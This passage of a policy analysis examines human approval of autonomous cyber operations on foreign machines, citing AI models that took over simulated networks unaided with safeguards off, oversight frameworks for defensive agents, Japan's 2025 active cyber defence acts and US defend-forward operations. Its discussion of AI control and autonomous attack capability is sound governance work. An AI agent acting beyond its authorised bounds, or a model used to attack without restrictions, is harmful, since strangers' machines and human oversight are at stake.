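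Stroppa concludes that autonomous software can't yet make these assessments, partly because nobody can encode qualitative judgment in a program. That reason is weaker now that AI models can weigh qualitative considerations in writing. They may still lack the relevant facts, such as what the neutral government told an ambassador an hour ago. They also have no authority to decide which of a state's interests are essential.

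### Whether the law requires a human

No general rule of international law requires a human to approve a cyber operation. Liivoja and Väljataga (2021), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law*, found that a UN working group had noted autonomy as a possible source of mistrust but had not treated it as changing the basic legal questions. Haataja accepts in principle that Chaos could act lawfully in self-defence if it made every assessment correctly. France's position on necessity comes closest to requiring human approval. Stroppa describes it as leaving the plea to a discretionary political decision in each case, a condition that software acting on a general instruction would not meet.

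Stroppa would let software act alone only in retorsion, unfriendly but lawful acts such as blocking another state's traffic or slowing an intruder down. Most of these acts stay inside the defender's network, where the approval rule already allows autonomy. But Stroppa also suggests that software might gain access to the adversary's network and hold that access unused until the state decides what to do. Gaining access could already be a breach under the French view, and it requires a signature under the approval rule.

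Human approval is a prudent policy, but it doesn't make an unlawful response lawful. If a minister approves a countermeasure against the wrong state, the breach is the same as if software had chosen the target. Approval reduces the risk of targeting the wrong state only if the approver sees the evidence about who is responsible, knows how the host government answered, and has time to refuse.

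## Getting a human decision in time

How long an approver can take depends on how fast the attack moves and on how long the response would take anyway.

### How fast intrusions move

An intruder can take a single step in seconds but usually needs hours to take over a whole network. The security company CrowdStrike found that in 2024 criminals took 48 minutes on average to get from the first computer they entered to a second one, and 51 seconds in the fastest case. In 51 seconds, a defender can't get approval by email and isolate the first machine before the intruder reaches the second.

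Recent figures for complete network takeovers come from tests of AI models. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated company network for practice attacks. AISI had planted a weak route for the models to find in its earlier ranges, but not in this one. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network without human help in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra, its predecessor, took a median of 42.6 hours, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

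Progress has been quick. The first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a weakly defended network, did so only in April, in three of ten attempts. AISI thinks the attack would take people 20 hours.

These times don't directly predict how long a real intrusion would take. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. But many hospitals are easier to break into than Zero Energy. An attack as fast as the best run could start at midnight and finish before anyone came to work.

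Criminals already use such tools. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency says the attackers are exploiting familiar weaknesses, but faster, more persistently and on a larger scale.

### The governance latency gap

Yazdinejad and colleagues, whose paper the Balsillie School of International Affairs published in July 2026, describe a "governance latency gap". It arises when a system can stay safe only by acting faster than people can judge and authorise the action. Their example is an electricity grid that must isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds to prevent a cascade of failures, while the procedures for authorising this take minutes or longer. They would move the human decision to the design stage, under four principles:

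1. **Bounded autonomy.** The operator declares an "autonomy envelope", which lists the actions the software may take, the equipment it must never alter, the time limits and the safe state it falls back to.
2. **Escalation thresholds.** The software turns to a person when an action runs too long, its confidence is too low, or the risk or the effect on outsiders is too high. It then asks for authorisation or continues with reduced powers.
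3. **Auditability.** Third parties can reconstruct each decision afterwards from protected logs.
4. **Coordination across borders.** Neighbouring operators agree in advance how to notify one another and which automated actions they accept.

The second principle comes close to the approval rule, but the paper also gives a formula that requires approval only when the effect on outsiders exceeds a threshold, which an operator could set high. A drafter who wants the approval rule should set the threshold at zero for changes to outside machines. The drafter should also specify which kinds of deception need approval, because Yazdinejad and colleagues list deception both among the actions that software may take alone and among those that require a person. The rule should let software deploy a tarpit alone but require a person to approve a counterstrike.

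Like the power generator in Denning and Strawser's example, the substation is inside the operator's own network, so it supports autonomy only at home.

Automated action without human approval is disputed even on a defender's own networks. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks a human has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it. An attacker can easily tell whether a break-in worked, but a defender often can't tell whether a defence did, and a bad firewall rule can cause the outage it was meant to prevent. The NCSC suggests judging automation by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Isolating one office laptop does well on all five, so there is little reason to wait for approval. Entering someone else's server does badly on most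 of them, and it is even harder to tell whether it worked.

### One incident, from seconds to hours

Take the hypothetical ransomware server in a neutral country again, and suppose that one hospital's software raises the alarm at 02:00 on a Saturday.

| Time | Step | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | Isolate the infected ward computer and block the server's address at the hospital's gateway | Software, within seconds |
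| 02:01 | Send the address to the national CERT, which warns other hospitals | Software |
| 02:10 | Send the logs to the hosting firm and the neutral country's CERT | Software |
| 04:00 | Confirm that the server is directing attacks on 14 hospitals, five of which can't block it | Analysts |
| 10:00 | Learn that the neutral country has nobody who can act before Monday | Diplomats and the CERT |
| 10:30 | Prepare a way to lock the criminals out and rehearse it on a similar server | Specialists, with AI help |
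| 21:00 | Submit the approval file | Head of the operation |
| 21:40 | Approve the lockout, with limits | Minister |
| 22:00 | Enter the server and lock the criminals out | Software, within those limits |

The steps that have to happen in seconds all take place on the state's own networks or involve only sending a message, and the approval rule lets software take them without human approval. Approval takes 40 minutes out of 20 hours, or about 3 percent. If the minister's approval had not been required, the lockout would have happened at 21:20 instead of 22:00.

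The lockout may well come too late. At the median speed in AISI's test, an attack that began at 02:00 would be over by 17:30. But most of the delay comes from finding out, as the law on necessity requires, whether the neutral country will act, and from preparing the entry. During the preparation, the specialists can study only what any visitor to the server can see, because probing it further would need a signature.

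AI will probably shorten the preparation. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.5 solved a reverse-engineering task (working out how a program functions without its source code) in about ten minutes, where an expert might need 12 hours. If specialists could prepare the lockout in 20 minutes, a 40-minute approval would take twice as long as the preparation. The government can save time by having software draft the file while everyone waits for the hosting firm's answer, and by keeping an approver on duty. Covering all 168 hours of a week takes at least five people working 40 hours each, allowing for holidays. Their salaries are a modest expense for a state, though a small one may struggle to find five people who are senior enough.

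### Cases in which minutes matter abroad

Some attacks spread too fast for any such schedule. In January 2003, the number of machines infected by the Slammer worm initially doubled every 8.5 seconds, and the worm reached most of the vulnerable machines on the internet within ten minutes. A minister who needed 40 minutes to decide would have been half an hour too late. However, carriers and companies could respond usefully by filtering the worm's traffic on their own networks. A counter-worm fast enough to overtake Slammer would have added its own traffic to links that were already full, as Welchia did when it was released against the Blaster worm later that year.

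Traffic floods are a harder case because a flood can fill the victim's connection before the packets reach the victim's gateway, so only the upstream carrier can drop them in time. If the carrier has agreed by contract to act on automatic requests, the response counts as internal. The remaining option is to shut down the devices sending the flood. Rushing this would be dangerous because the devices may number in the thousands and belong to strangers.

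The strongest case for acting abroad within minutes is when thieves are copying stolen data onward. Suppose they have moved 50 gigabytes of patient records from a hospital to a relay server and start sending them to a second server at one gigabit per second. The transfer takes just under seven minutes, after which disabling the relay no longer protects the records. The hospital's software should have cut off the first transfer, but it may not have noticed a theft spread over weeks.

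A program that deletes stolen files from a relay server would be guessing that no other copy exists, and might destroy a bystander's data. A narrower option is standing approval to interrupt one relay's outgoing connections for an hour, if investigators know the server from earlier thefts and have checked who else uses it. This can be fast because people have done the investigation and approval in advance. If the relay is unfamiliar, the defender usually has to accept the loss.

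### Four ways to approve

Besides approval for each action, campaign or class of actions, some systems use a veto window. The software reports its next action and proceeds unless a person objects in time.

| Model | What the approver must see | How it turns into routine signing |
|---|---|---|
| Each action | The machine, the evidence against it, its other users, the exact effect and the way to undo it | Requests arrive faster than anyone can read them |
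| Each campaign | How the software picks its targets, the test results, the maximum number of machines and the conditions for stopping | New targets slip in under the old signature, and each renewal copies the last |
| Standing approval by class | Examples just inside and just outside the class, the expected error rate and a record of past uses | Nobody looks at single cases, and operators stretch the class to fit new ones |
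| Veto window | The same as for each action, plus the time left | Silence counts as consent, even when the officer is asleep |

The veto window does not satisfy the approval rule, because the software acts if nobody answers. Suppose a qualified person can see and stop an action in time on 95 percent of occasions. On average, two out of 40 actions will then go ahead with nobody able to stop them. If the software had to wait for approval, those two actions would be delayed instead, which is the safer failure when the machine belongs to somebody else.

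Approving each action separately works for the hospital server, where there is one target and a day to decide, but not for large numbers of alarms. At the ministry whose detector raised about 110 alarms a day, a single officer working an eight-hour shift would have about four minutes for each, and most of the alarms would be false. Campaign approval works better for botnets, provided it expires. The FBI's PlugX warrants lasted 14 days, which gave a judge regular opportunities to refuse. Standing approval also needs an expiry date, and it suits only reversible responses.

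### Why approvers stop reading

People tend to trust an automated adviser that is usually right. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave students a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was reliable but not perfect. Students with the aid missed events that it failed to report, and students without it did better on the monitoring task. Those with the aid also followed its wrong advice when it contradicted their training and other instruments that were always correct. Ministers and duty officers have more at stake than students, but they have less time and often can't check the instruments for themselves.

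A good detector strengthens the habit of signing requests unread. If a second check removes most of the ministry's false alarms, ten of the remaining eleven requests a day are real. An officer who signs all eleven unread will be right ten times and may never hear about the mistake, because the owner of the wrongly entered machine doesn't know whom to call. The file can also mislead an officer who reads it carefully. A minister who saw the "100% match" between Olympic Destroyer and North Korean malware, without the later analysis that exposed the forgery, would have had good reason to sign.

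A second approver helps only if they look at different evidence. If two approvers each independently miss one bad request in five, both will miss one in 25. If both read the same AI-written summary, they will tend to miss the same bad requests. One of them should therefore start from the raw logs, and somebody outside the operation should write the case against it.

Agencies can also test approving officers directly by including practice requests that should be refused, much as airports test screeners with fake weapons in luggage. An officer who approves most of these requests is not exercising judgment, even if the procedure requires it.

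### Borrowing limits from self-driving cars

Regulators of self-driving cars use the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which a car may drive itself. A car might be limited to motorways in good weather and have to hand over control otherwise. Kang and colleagues apply this idea to defensive software in *SecODD*. Their domain has four dimensions: the kind of machine or account, the time, the sensitivity of the data and the permitted response. In their example, an agent may isolate a test computer during normal operation, but it needs two people's approval to isolate a production system and may not revoke a whole organisation's passwords. The domain can widen under stated conditions, such as strong signs of ransomware.

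Within the domain the agent is always in one of four states. It can advise and wait for a person, take actions that it can reverse within a set time, take high-impact actions under prior authorisation with a review afterwards, or halt. Kang and colleagues also turn human oversight into a number P, the probability that a qualified person could override the agent within the time allowed, which they estimate from response logs and on-call records. It enters a score for how much responsibility falls on the organisation that deployed the agent:

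L = α · [action outside the domain] + β · (1 − P) + γ · [due-care conditions broken]

Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if false, and policymakers choose the weights α, β and γ. The score is for organising an investigation after an incident, not for setting damages.

Kang and colleagues describe two hypothetical failures. In the first, an agent detects a server renaming files in bulk, classifies this as ransomware and cuts the server off, although staff had approved the renaming as part of a data migration. People could have intervened and the action was reversible, so only the first term counts against the organisation. In the second, maintenance disrupts the clocks that one-time login codes depend on. The agent treats the failed logins as an attack, locks out every user and alerts a person only afterwards, so the second term counts as well. In both cases,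 somebody in the organisation knew about planned work that was missing from the software's information. An approver therefore adds most when the file includes information the software could not have had.

The framework's test for human control does not detect routine signing. It requires only that people respond quickly enough and that two of them approve the gravest actions, so an officer who clicks "approve" within three seconds scores very well on speed. Kang and colleagues say the person must understand the action, but they offer no measure of understanding. Practice requests would provide one. They also wrote the framework for a defender's own systems and have not tried it in a working security centre. To use it abroad, a drafter would have to add the owner's authorisation as a fifth dimension and keep the agent in the advisory state wherever that authorisation is missing.

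Anna Knack and Ant Burke, of the Alan Turing Institute in London, have worked on authorised bounds, the limits within which a defensive agent may act. They also helped write a 2023 roadmap for autonomous cyber defence with Lohn and other colleagues. According to the *Summary of Autonomous Cyber Defense* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, experts disagreed about which tasks such agents should have and where they should operate. Despite that disagreement, a drafter can start with the explicit limits on irreversible actions that Knack and Burke call for. In the hospital case, this means that a signature for the lockout does not authorise deletion.

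### An approval file for the hospital server

The file should fit on one page, because a minister has to be able to read it in the 40 minutes and still have time to ask questions. In the hypothetical case it could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | Lock the criminals out of one rented server in the neutral country for up to 72 hours |
| Harm if we wait | The server is attacking five hospitals that can't block it; two have stopped taking emergency patients |
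| Evidence | Logs from 14 hospitals show orders from this address, the latest at 20:35; an analyst checked three sets of raw logs by hand |
| What we don't know | Who the criminals are, and whether they have a spare server |
| Other users | A local clinic keeps its appointment system on the same machine |
| Milder steps | Nine hospitals have blocked the address; the host has ignored two requests; the neutral country's CERT can't act before Monday |
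| Legal ground | Necessity, according to the legal adviser; no evidence that a state is responsible, so no countermeasure |
| Exact action | Change the criminals' login details and suspend their control program; delete nothing |
| Worst plausible result | The clinic loses its appointment system for the weekend |
| How to undo it | Restore the saved settings, which took 15 minutes in rehearsal |
| Limits on the software | This machine only, between 22:00 and 23:00; stop if it differs from the description or the clinic's system goes down |
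| Case against, from an officer outside the team | The criminals may notice and destroy the keys to the files they have locked |
| Notice | The ambassador calls the neutral government as the operation starts |
| Decision | Approved at 21:40 for this server alone. "Nine hospitals have backups, and the other five can't wait for Monday. Copy any keys we find before suspending the program." |

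## Writing approval into law: Japan's active cyber defence

Japanese law requires approval, which the government in the hospital example sought out of caution. On 16 May 2025, Japan's parliament passed two acts on active cyber defence. The first covers incident reports, communications data and an oversight commission. The second lets the police and the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military, enter other people's computers and disable what attackers have put there.

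### What officers may do, and when

The Cabinet Secretariat's *Act on the Arrangement of Related Laws*, the second of the two acts, gives the power to individual police officers whom the head of the National Police Agency has named as having the necessary knowledge and ability. An officer may act after noticing traffic or data that somebody is using, or seems to be using, for an attack. The need must also be urgent because serious harm to life, body or property is otherwise likely. The law therefore gives no power to punish an attack that is over.

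The officer can deal with the problem remotely or order the machine's administrator to deal with it. Either way, the measures may not go beyond what is ordinarily needed to prevent the harm, and the officer must not needlessly disrupt anyone's legitimate business.

The National Cybersecurity Office's briefing *On the Cyber Response Capability Strengthening Act and the Arrangement Act* (2025) describes three steps. The officer logs in, through a vulnerability if necessary, checks which programs are installed and running, then stops or deletes the attack program or changes the settings to lock the attackers out. The briefing notes that a hijacked server usually has a way in, because the hijackers used one, though they may have since closed it. According to *New Legislation Signals Japan's Shift to "Active" Cyber Defense*, the authorities could also flood an attacker's server with requests until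 it stops working. This is harder to reconcile with the duty to spare legitimate business, because a flood can slow service for other customers on the same connection.

The police act alone in most cases. The prime minister can order the Self-Defense Forces to join them against a highly organised and planned attack from abroad on important computers, such as those of ministries or power companies. Three conditions apply:

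- The attack is likely to cause disruption that is hard to repair and seriously endangers national security.
- The forces have technology or information that is indispensable for preventing it.
- The National Public Safety Commission, which supervises the police, has asked for the forces or agreed to their use.

The order must specify the attack, the computers to protect, the measures to take and the period it covers. The prime minister must end it early if it is no longer needed. Soldiers who guard the computers of Japan's own forces can use the same powers without such an order. They can also protect the computers of American forces in Japan if the Americans ask and the defence minister agrees.

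### Approval for a server abroad

If officers have no good reason to think that a computer is in Japan, they must follow the procedure for computers abroad. Among the police, only National Police Agency officers, not local ones, may then act. The National Security Council's *Guidelines on the Operation of Access and Neutralisation Measures* (2025) add steps to those in the act.

| Who | What they do | Can officers skip it in an emergency? |
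|---|---|---|
| National Security Council | Discusses a policy for responding, typically to a whole campaign of attacks | The guidelines make no exception, but one policy can cover many operations |
| National Cybersecurity Office | Assigns each operation to the police, the forces or both | The guidelines make no exception |
| Foreign minister | Checks that the operation stays within international law | The act makes no exception |
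| Oversight commission | Approves the request if it meets the conditions of the act | Yes, but officers must notify the commission promptly afterwards |
| National Police Agency chief or defence minister | Commands the officers who carry it out | No |

If the prime minister has to order the Self-Defense Forces in, the cabinet must also approve the order.

The act requires officers to consult the foreign minister but doesn't explicitly require the minister's agreement. Officers must attach the result of the consultation to their request, so the commission would see any objection.

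The emergency exception applies when there is no time to get the commission's approval. The act gives the example of a server sending traffic that seriously disrupts, or may seriously disrupt, an important computer. Many live attacks on a power company or a ministry would fit that description, so the exception could cover the cases for which parliament passed the law. The commission checks afterwards whether the officers acted properly, and can send their superiors recommendations for changes.

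The commission has a chair and four members, whom the prime minister appoints with the consent of both houses of parliament. It must report to parliament how many requests it received, how many it approved and how many after-the-fact notices it received, with separate figures for the police and the forces. It must also report the number and substance of its recommendations. If the notices outnumber the approvals, parliament will know that acting without prior approval has become the normal route rather than the exception. But the commission doesn't have to report the number of machines involved, the countries they were in or any damage.

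Officers must also tell the machine's administrator what they did, unless this would hamper the defence or they can't find the administrator. The act does not require anyone to tell the host country's government.

### Powers to act before powers to look

The government set up the commission in April 2026, and the powers to enter computers took effect on 1 October. The powers to collect communications data may start as late as 23 November 2027, according to Recorded Future's *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026). That could leave a gap of nearly 14 months between the two sets of powers.

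The data would help officers trace attackers through relays, because traffic records can show which other machines have been in contact with the last relay. The police found that 99.4 percent of the attack-related packets they observed in 2024 came from foreign addresses, and the new powers cover traffic that enters, leaves or crosses Japan. Software will select technical details such as addresses and commands and delete the rest before anyone sees it.

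Until then, officers depend on police investigations, foreign governments and reports from companies. Since 1 October, operators that the government has designated as critical infrastructure (257 in July 2025) have had to report attacks on their important systems. Recorded Future, a security company, thinks the main difficulty will be connecting these clues quickly enough to recognise a campaign. It expects attackers to favour foreign subsidiaries and smaller suppliers, which do not have to report attacks.

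### GMO asks for help

The first public test came within a month. Intruders broke into a GMO Internet Group service that rents servers to people who trade currencies automatically. Stan (2026) reports in *GMO asks Japan to use new cyber defence powers after hack* that the breach may have affected up to 26,739 servers, and that from 21 October customers noticed trades they had not made. The attackers demanded money and threatened to place more orders through accounts at over 70 brokers, leak data and launch a ransomware attack. GMO refused to pay, and on 24 October it asked the state to trace, block and neutralise the attackers' infrastructure.

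Commentators questioned whether GMO was entitled to such help, because it is not one of the designated operators. *What "Active Cyber Defence" and the "Cyber Response Capability Strengthening Act" Are and Are Not*, by the blogger Jxck (2026), replies that the question does not arise, because the law has no procedure for a company to request an operation. A victim reports the crime, and the police decide how to respond.

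The act supports this reading. The police can act only against an urgent danger to life, body or property, but the victim can be anyone, and a stream of fraudulent trades could qualify. The victim's status matters more for involving the Self-Defense Forces, because the prime minister can order them to act only to protect one of the important computers listed in the law. Status also affects priorities, since the Council's guidelines describe the typical case as a repeated campaign against the state or critical infrastructure, which is very different from an attack on a service for currency traders.

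On 26 October, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told ministers that the government would choose among all its options, including access and neutralisation, against attacks it had fully investigated (Nihon Jiji Shimbun, *Tamaki Proposes Revising the Active Cyber Defence Law*, 2026). Three days later, Jiji Press's *Japan Govt Seeks Website Block after GMO Cyberattack* (2026) reported that the communications ministry had asked carriers, through an industry association, to block a website believed to be behind the GMO cyberattack. The carriers did not say whether they had blocked it.

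There is no public report that officers entered the attackers' servers. This is weak evidence that they didn't, because the government does not announce such operations, as Jxck explains. By the end of October the attackers had also published customer data, so disabling a server could no longer prevent its release.

Blocking a website at Japanese carriers is a domestic measure, but it raises a constitutional problem. To block one site, carriers have to check which sites all their users are visiting, and Article 21 of the constitution guarantees the secrecy of communications.

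### A thousand servers and an emergency package

The GMO breach was one of dozens at Japanese companies and agencies that autumn. In November, Japan's coordinating CERT, JPCERT/CC, announced that about 1,000 servers probably used for AI-driven attacks had been online since October. It was tracking 600 to 700 of them, according to The Straits Times' *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* (2026). Most hosted AI-powered tools such as Artex, which is made for penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). The servers appeared to be searching for vulnerable sites and trying to steal configuration files.

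JPCERT/CC and foreign security firms found these servers in about six weeks without the new communications powers, so Japan can still find some attackers' servers before those powers take effect in 2027. The result may overstate how well this method works, because some of the servers were openly accessible and more careful attackers would hide theirs. Some of the 1,000 servers may also belong to legitimate security testers, who use the same kind of tool.

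The commission would struggle to review so many servers one by one. At an hour each, 650 servers would take about 16 working weeks, and the attackers could have moved to new ones by then. It would make more sense to group the servers by operator and ask hosting firms to deal with most of them.

Yuichiro Tamaki, who leads the opposition Democratic Party for the People, said on 27 October that the law might already be out of date. He admitted that his party had not had frontier AI in mind when it drafted an earlier bill in 2024, and he doubted that the law accounted for high-speed attack and defence by AI. He wants rules that would let defenders use AI models without the built-in restrictions on helping with attacks. Such rules would improve the defenders' tools but would not settle who approves their use, and he has not published a draft that does so.

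The government announced a 10 billion yen ($63 million) package on 6 November. According to ABC News' *Japan announces emergency cybersecurity package following a wave of attacks* (2026), the government will improve its ability to get into hackers' servers, set up a team that uses AI to counter hackers and find weaknesses, and send rescue teams to companies under attack. The commission's five members will also receive more requests as the government's capacity to enter servers grows.

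### Objections at home and abroad

Critics worry most about surveillance. They argue that addresses and connection patterns can identify people almost as well as message content can, especially with AI analysis, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Japan's New Cybersecurity Law Signals More Offensive Posture*. The foundation also finds it unclear how independent the commission will be. The government replies that it will not look at the text of messages, that the commission must approve any collection without consent, and that purely domestic traffic is exempt. The lower house added a clause against unduly restricting the secrecy of communications.

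The exemption for domestic traffic may not last. Jiji Press's *Japan Mulling Expanding Cyberdefense Monitoring to Domestic Comms* (2026) reported on 9 November that the government and the ruling bloc were considering whether to end it, because some politicians thought foreign traffic alone would not provide enough information. The exemption offers little reassurance when its removal was under discussion a year before the original powers had to take effect.

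In *The Active Cyber Defence Bill Is a Bill for Constant Internet Surveillance and Cyber Pre-emptive Attack!*, the lawyer Yuichi Kaido (2025) also opposes the bill because he considers neutralisation a first strike that violates Japan's constitution, which renounces war. Japan Press Weekly's *Gov't strategy will allow for constant surveillance of general public* (2025) likewise argues that entering a server abroad could count as a pre-emptive act of war.

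The government treats these operations as emergency police work below the level of an armed attack. It has the better argument here, since deleting a program from a hijacked server falls well short of an armed attack. It also says that an operation abroad would stay within international law, relying on necessity if it infringed another state's sovereignty. China or Russia might still retaliate if it found that Japanese soldiers had accessed a computer on its territory, even if Tokyo called it police work. Consulting the foreign minister makes it more likely that someone will consider this risk before an operation.

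Kaido also distrusts the police, citing the wrongful case that their public security investigators built against the machinery maker Ohkawara Kakohki. This objection matters for approval because the commission will decide largely on evidence from the police or the Self-Defense Forces. The commission, too, therefore needs an outside opinion.

### How much of the approval rule the law contains

The act does not mention autonomous responses. The automation described in the government's briefing is software that sorts communications data. The act gives the power to enter a computer to a named officer who has recognised a danger and acts under a superior's command. That wording would be very hard to apply to a system that chose and entered a foreign server before any officer knew of the attack. The same is true under the emergency exception, which removes the need for the commission's prior approval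 but still leaves the decision to an officer.

In this respect the law contains the core of the approval rule. For servers abroad, it requires more than the one human signature that would satisfy the rule. It also covers third parties' computers inside Japan, so it doesn't treat the whole country as the state's own network.

The act is much less clear about how much an officer may leave to software after getting approval. It does not specify whether an approval covers one action, a campaign or a class of actions. An officer might therefore get one approval and let an AI agent pick hundreds of targets. The commission could prevent this by approving only requests that list the target machines or define them narrowly, but a later commission could be more lenient. Parliament could settle the matter by requiring every request to limit which targets the software may choose.

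## Giving the military standing authority: the United States' defend-forward doctrine

The United States once had an approval process about as demanding as Japan's, but loosened it in 2018. Since then, the Defense Department has been able to approve many operations on foreign machines without asking the White House about each one.

### From the White House to the Pentagon

President Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20) in October 2012. It was secret until The Guardian published the text, leaked by Edward Snowden, in June 2013. An operation needed the president's approval if it was reasonably likely to have significant consequences, such as deaths, serious damage to property, retaliation against the United States or serious harm to its foreign policy. Lesser operations went through committees where other departments could object. Agencies were supposed to try network defence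 and law enforcement first, and normally to get the consent of any country where the effects would occur. In an emergency, the defence secretary could act against an imminent threat without waiting for the president.

PPD-20 also defined a separate category of defensive measures that do not access any computer without authorisation from its owner or operator. This definition resembles the authorisation test for where a defender's own network ends.

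In August 2018 President Trump replaced the directive with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13). The text is still classified, but Paul Ney, then the Defense Department's general counsel, said in a March 2020 speech that it allows the president to delegate "well-defined authorities" to the defence secretary for time-sensitive military operations in cyberspace. Also in August 2018, Congress passed a defence act for 2019 that classed secret military cyber operations as traditional military activity, which exempted them from the stricter procedure for covert action. The act also approved in advance the disruption of active campaigns by Russia, China, North Korea and Iran. Katie Sutton, the Pentagon's top civilian official for cyber policy, still traces the department's posture to these 2018 authorities, as Otto (2026) reports in *Pentagon cyber chief*.

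Supporters of delegation argued that it let the military act faster. Gary Corn, Cyber Command's general counsel until 2019, told CyberScoop that the memorandum had been key to the command's success. When the Biden administration reviewed the policy in 2022, Representative Mike Gallagher objected that hostile operations already moved extraordinarily fast and that nobody could believe "more speed bumps help", according to WisPolitics. The State Department and others complained that the military could act without weighing diplomacy. The State and Defense Departments worked out an arrangement for warning countries before American operators entered their networks, though PubKGroup, a digest of press reports, noted that Biden had not yet approved it.

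Gallagher's argument is weaker than it sounds. An attack may take seconds, but the operations in question took weeks or months to prepare, and spending a day of that time consulting the State Department does little harm. Volume is a better argument for delegation. Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, about 22 a day, and expected more in 2026, according to Nextgov's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026). The total includes defensive work and support for other commands, and the command doesn't publish the share that involved foreign machines, but a president clearly can't study even a modest fraction of these missions.

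### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In December 2025, Nextgov's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* (2025) reported that the administration would re-examine NSPM-13. Three months later, Cooper, Chertoff and Pillay (2026), in *Trump Admin Cyber Strategy Centers Private Sector in Offensive Cyber Operations*, still described an update as planned. A new version would probably be classified too, so outsiders may not learn of it. (They may also be confused by the numbering, which restarted in Trump's second term. White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) is about securing the government's own systems and has nothing to do with the 2018 series.)

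The public evidence all suggests that the US military is gaining more freedom to act in cyberspace. Cooper and colleagues report that Congress gave $1 billion for offensive cyber operations in 2025, while the administration cut roughly $1.2 billion from civilian cyber defence. Nextgov's *US lists offensive cyberattacks in counterterrorism strategy* (2026) reports that the counterterrorism strategy of May 2026 added offensive cyber operations to the list of possible responses. In *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026), the head of Cyber Command told senators that the new national cyber strategy gives cyber forces "additional operational latitude", but the statement doesn't explain what that latitude consists of.

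That strategy, published on 6 March 2026, promises to defeat adversaries "before they breach our networks and systems". Commentators disagree about how new this is. *Brief, Bold and Beautiful?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, calls the emphasis on pre-emptive disruption a major departure, whereas the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy* (2026) finds that each of the strategy's six parts mirrors earlier policy. On pre-emption, the second reading is more convincing, because the Pentagon had been promising for eight years to stop attacks at their source. In September 2026 the department was about to issue its first overarching cyber strategy since 2023. Defense One's *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* (2026) also stresses continuity with earlier policy, though officials expected commanders to begin planning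 cyber operations alongside airstrikes.

### Defending forward

The Pentagon's 2018 cyber strategy introduced "defend forward", which means disrupting hostile activity at its source, including activity well below the level of armed conflict. Under Cyber Command's related concept of "persistent engagement", operators are supposed to stay in constant contact with adversaries, watching them, exposing their tools and disrupting their operations, instead of waiting for an attack serious enough to justify a response. Much of this contact takes place on machines that belong to neither side.

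The government has acknowledged few of the operations, and most of what is known about them comes from journalists.

**Glowing Symphony** (November 2016) came before the doctrine and shows how the older approval process worked. To destroy the Islamic State's online propaganda operation, Cyber Command stole administrators' passwords, then locked the administrators out and deleted their files. Dina Temple-Raston's *How the U.S. Hacked ISIS* (NPR, 2019) describes how planners had to convince officials that they could remove the group's material without touching other customers' files on the same servers.

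Those servers were in other countries, some of them allies. Ellen Nakashima reported in The Washington Post in May 2017 that the Pentagon did not want to tell the host governments, because the news might leak. The CIA, the FBI and the State Department thought governments that found out later would cooperate less. The administration eventually notified about 15 countries, and Cyber Command acted in only five or six. NPR's sources thought the propaganda operation never fully recovered, but some of Nakashima's said the group soon put material back up elsewhere. The Islamic State was also losing its territory at the time, so it is hard to tell how much of the decline the hackers caused.

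**The Internet Research Agency** was a company in St Petersburg that ran false social media accounts to influence American voters. On the day of the November 2018 congressional elections, Cyber Command cut off its internet access and kept it offline for a day or so while the votes were counted. In February 2019, Nakashima described this as an early use of the new authorities. Trump later told a Washington Post columnist that he had personally authorised the operation, so presidents can evidently still be involved in the gravest cases after delegating authority.

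A Russian news site linked to the company said the attack had failed but had wiped rented servers in Sweden and Estonia. If that is true, an operation against a Russian target altered machines in two friendly countries. It is not publicly known whether anyone told their governments.

**TrickBot** was a botnet of at least a million computers, which criminals rented out for spreading ransomware. American officials feared that somebody would use it to disrupt the November 2020 election. In late September and again on 1 October, someone sent infected computers a new configuration file that listed each computer's own address as the control server's. Brian Krebs explained that this cut the computers off from the criminals. The Washington Post then identified Cyber Command as the sender.

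Officials did not expect to destroy the botnet, and the operators soon recovered many of the machines. Microsoft separately used a court order to act against the control servers, and reported on 20 October that it had disabled 120 of the 128 it had identified. Even so, American agencies warned hospitals at the end of that month that criminals were using TrickBot to attack them. The election passed without the feared disruption, but that is weak evidence that the operations prevented it, because nobody knows whether anyone had planned one.

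Of the three cases, TrickBot is the closest to the problem of the approval rule. Like the FBI's stop command in the Coreflood takedown, the new file changed a setting on a very large number of strangers' computers. The FBI had to explain its plan to a judge, but no public document shows who approved Cyber Command's plan, how the software chose the computers or what limit anyone set on their number.

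**Hunt-forward missions** raise fewer difficulties. A partner government invites American specialists to look for intruders on its networks, and the specialists often publish the malware they find. According to Rudd, teams have deployed more than a hundred times in recent years to over 30 countries, with more than two dozen missions in 2025. If the network is defined by authorisation, these missions are internal because the host has authorised the team. Software could then do whatever the invitation covers without separate approval.

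### Settling into limits, or provoking

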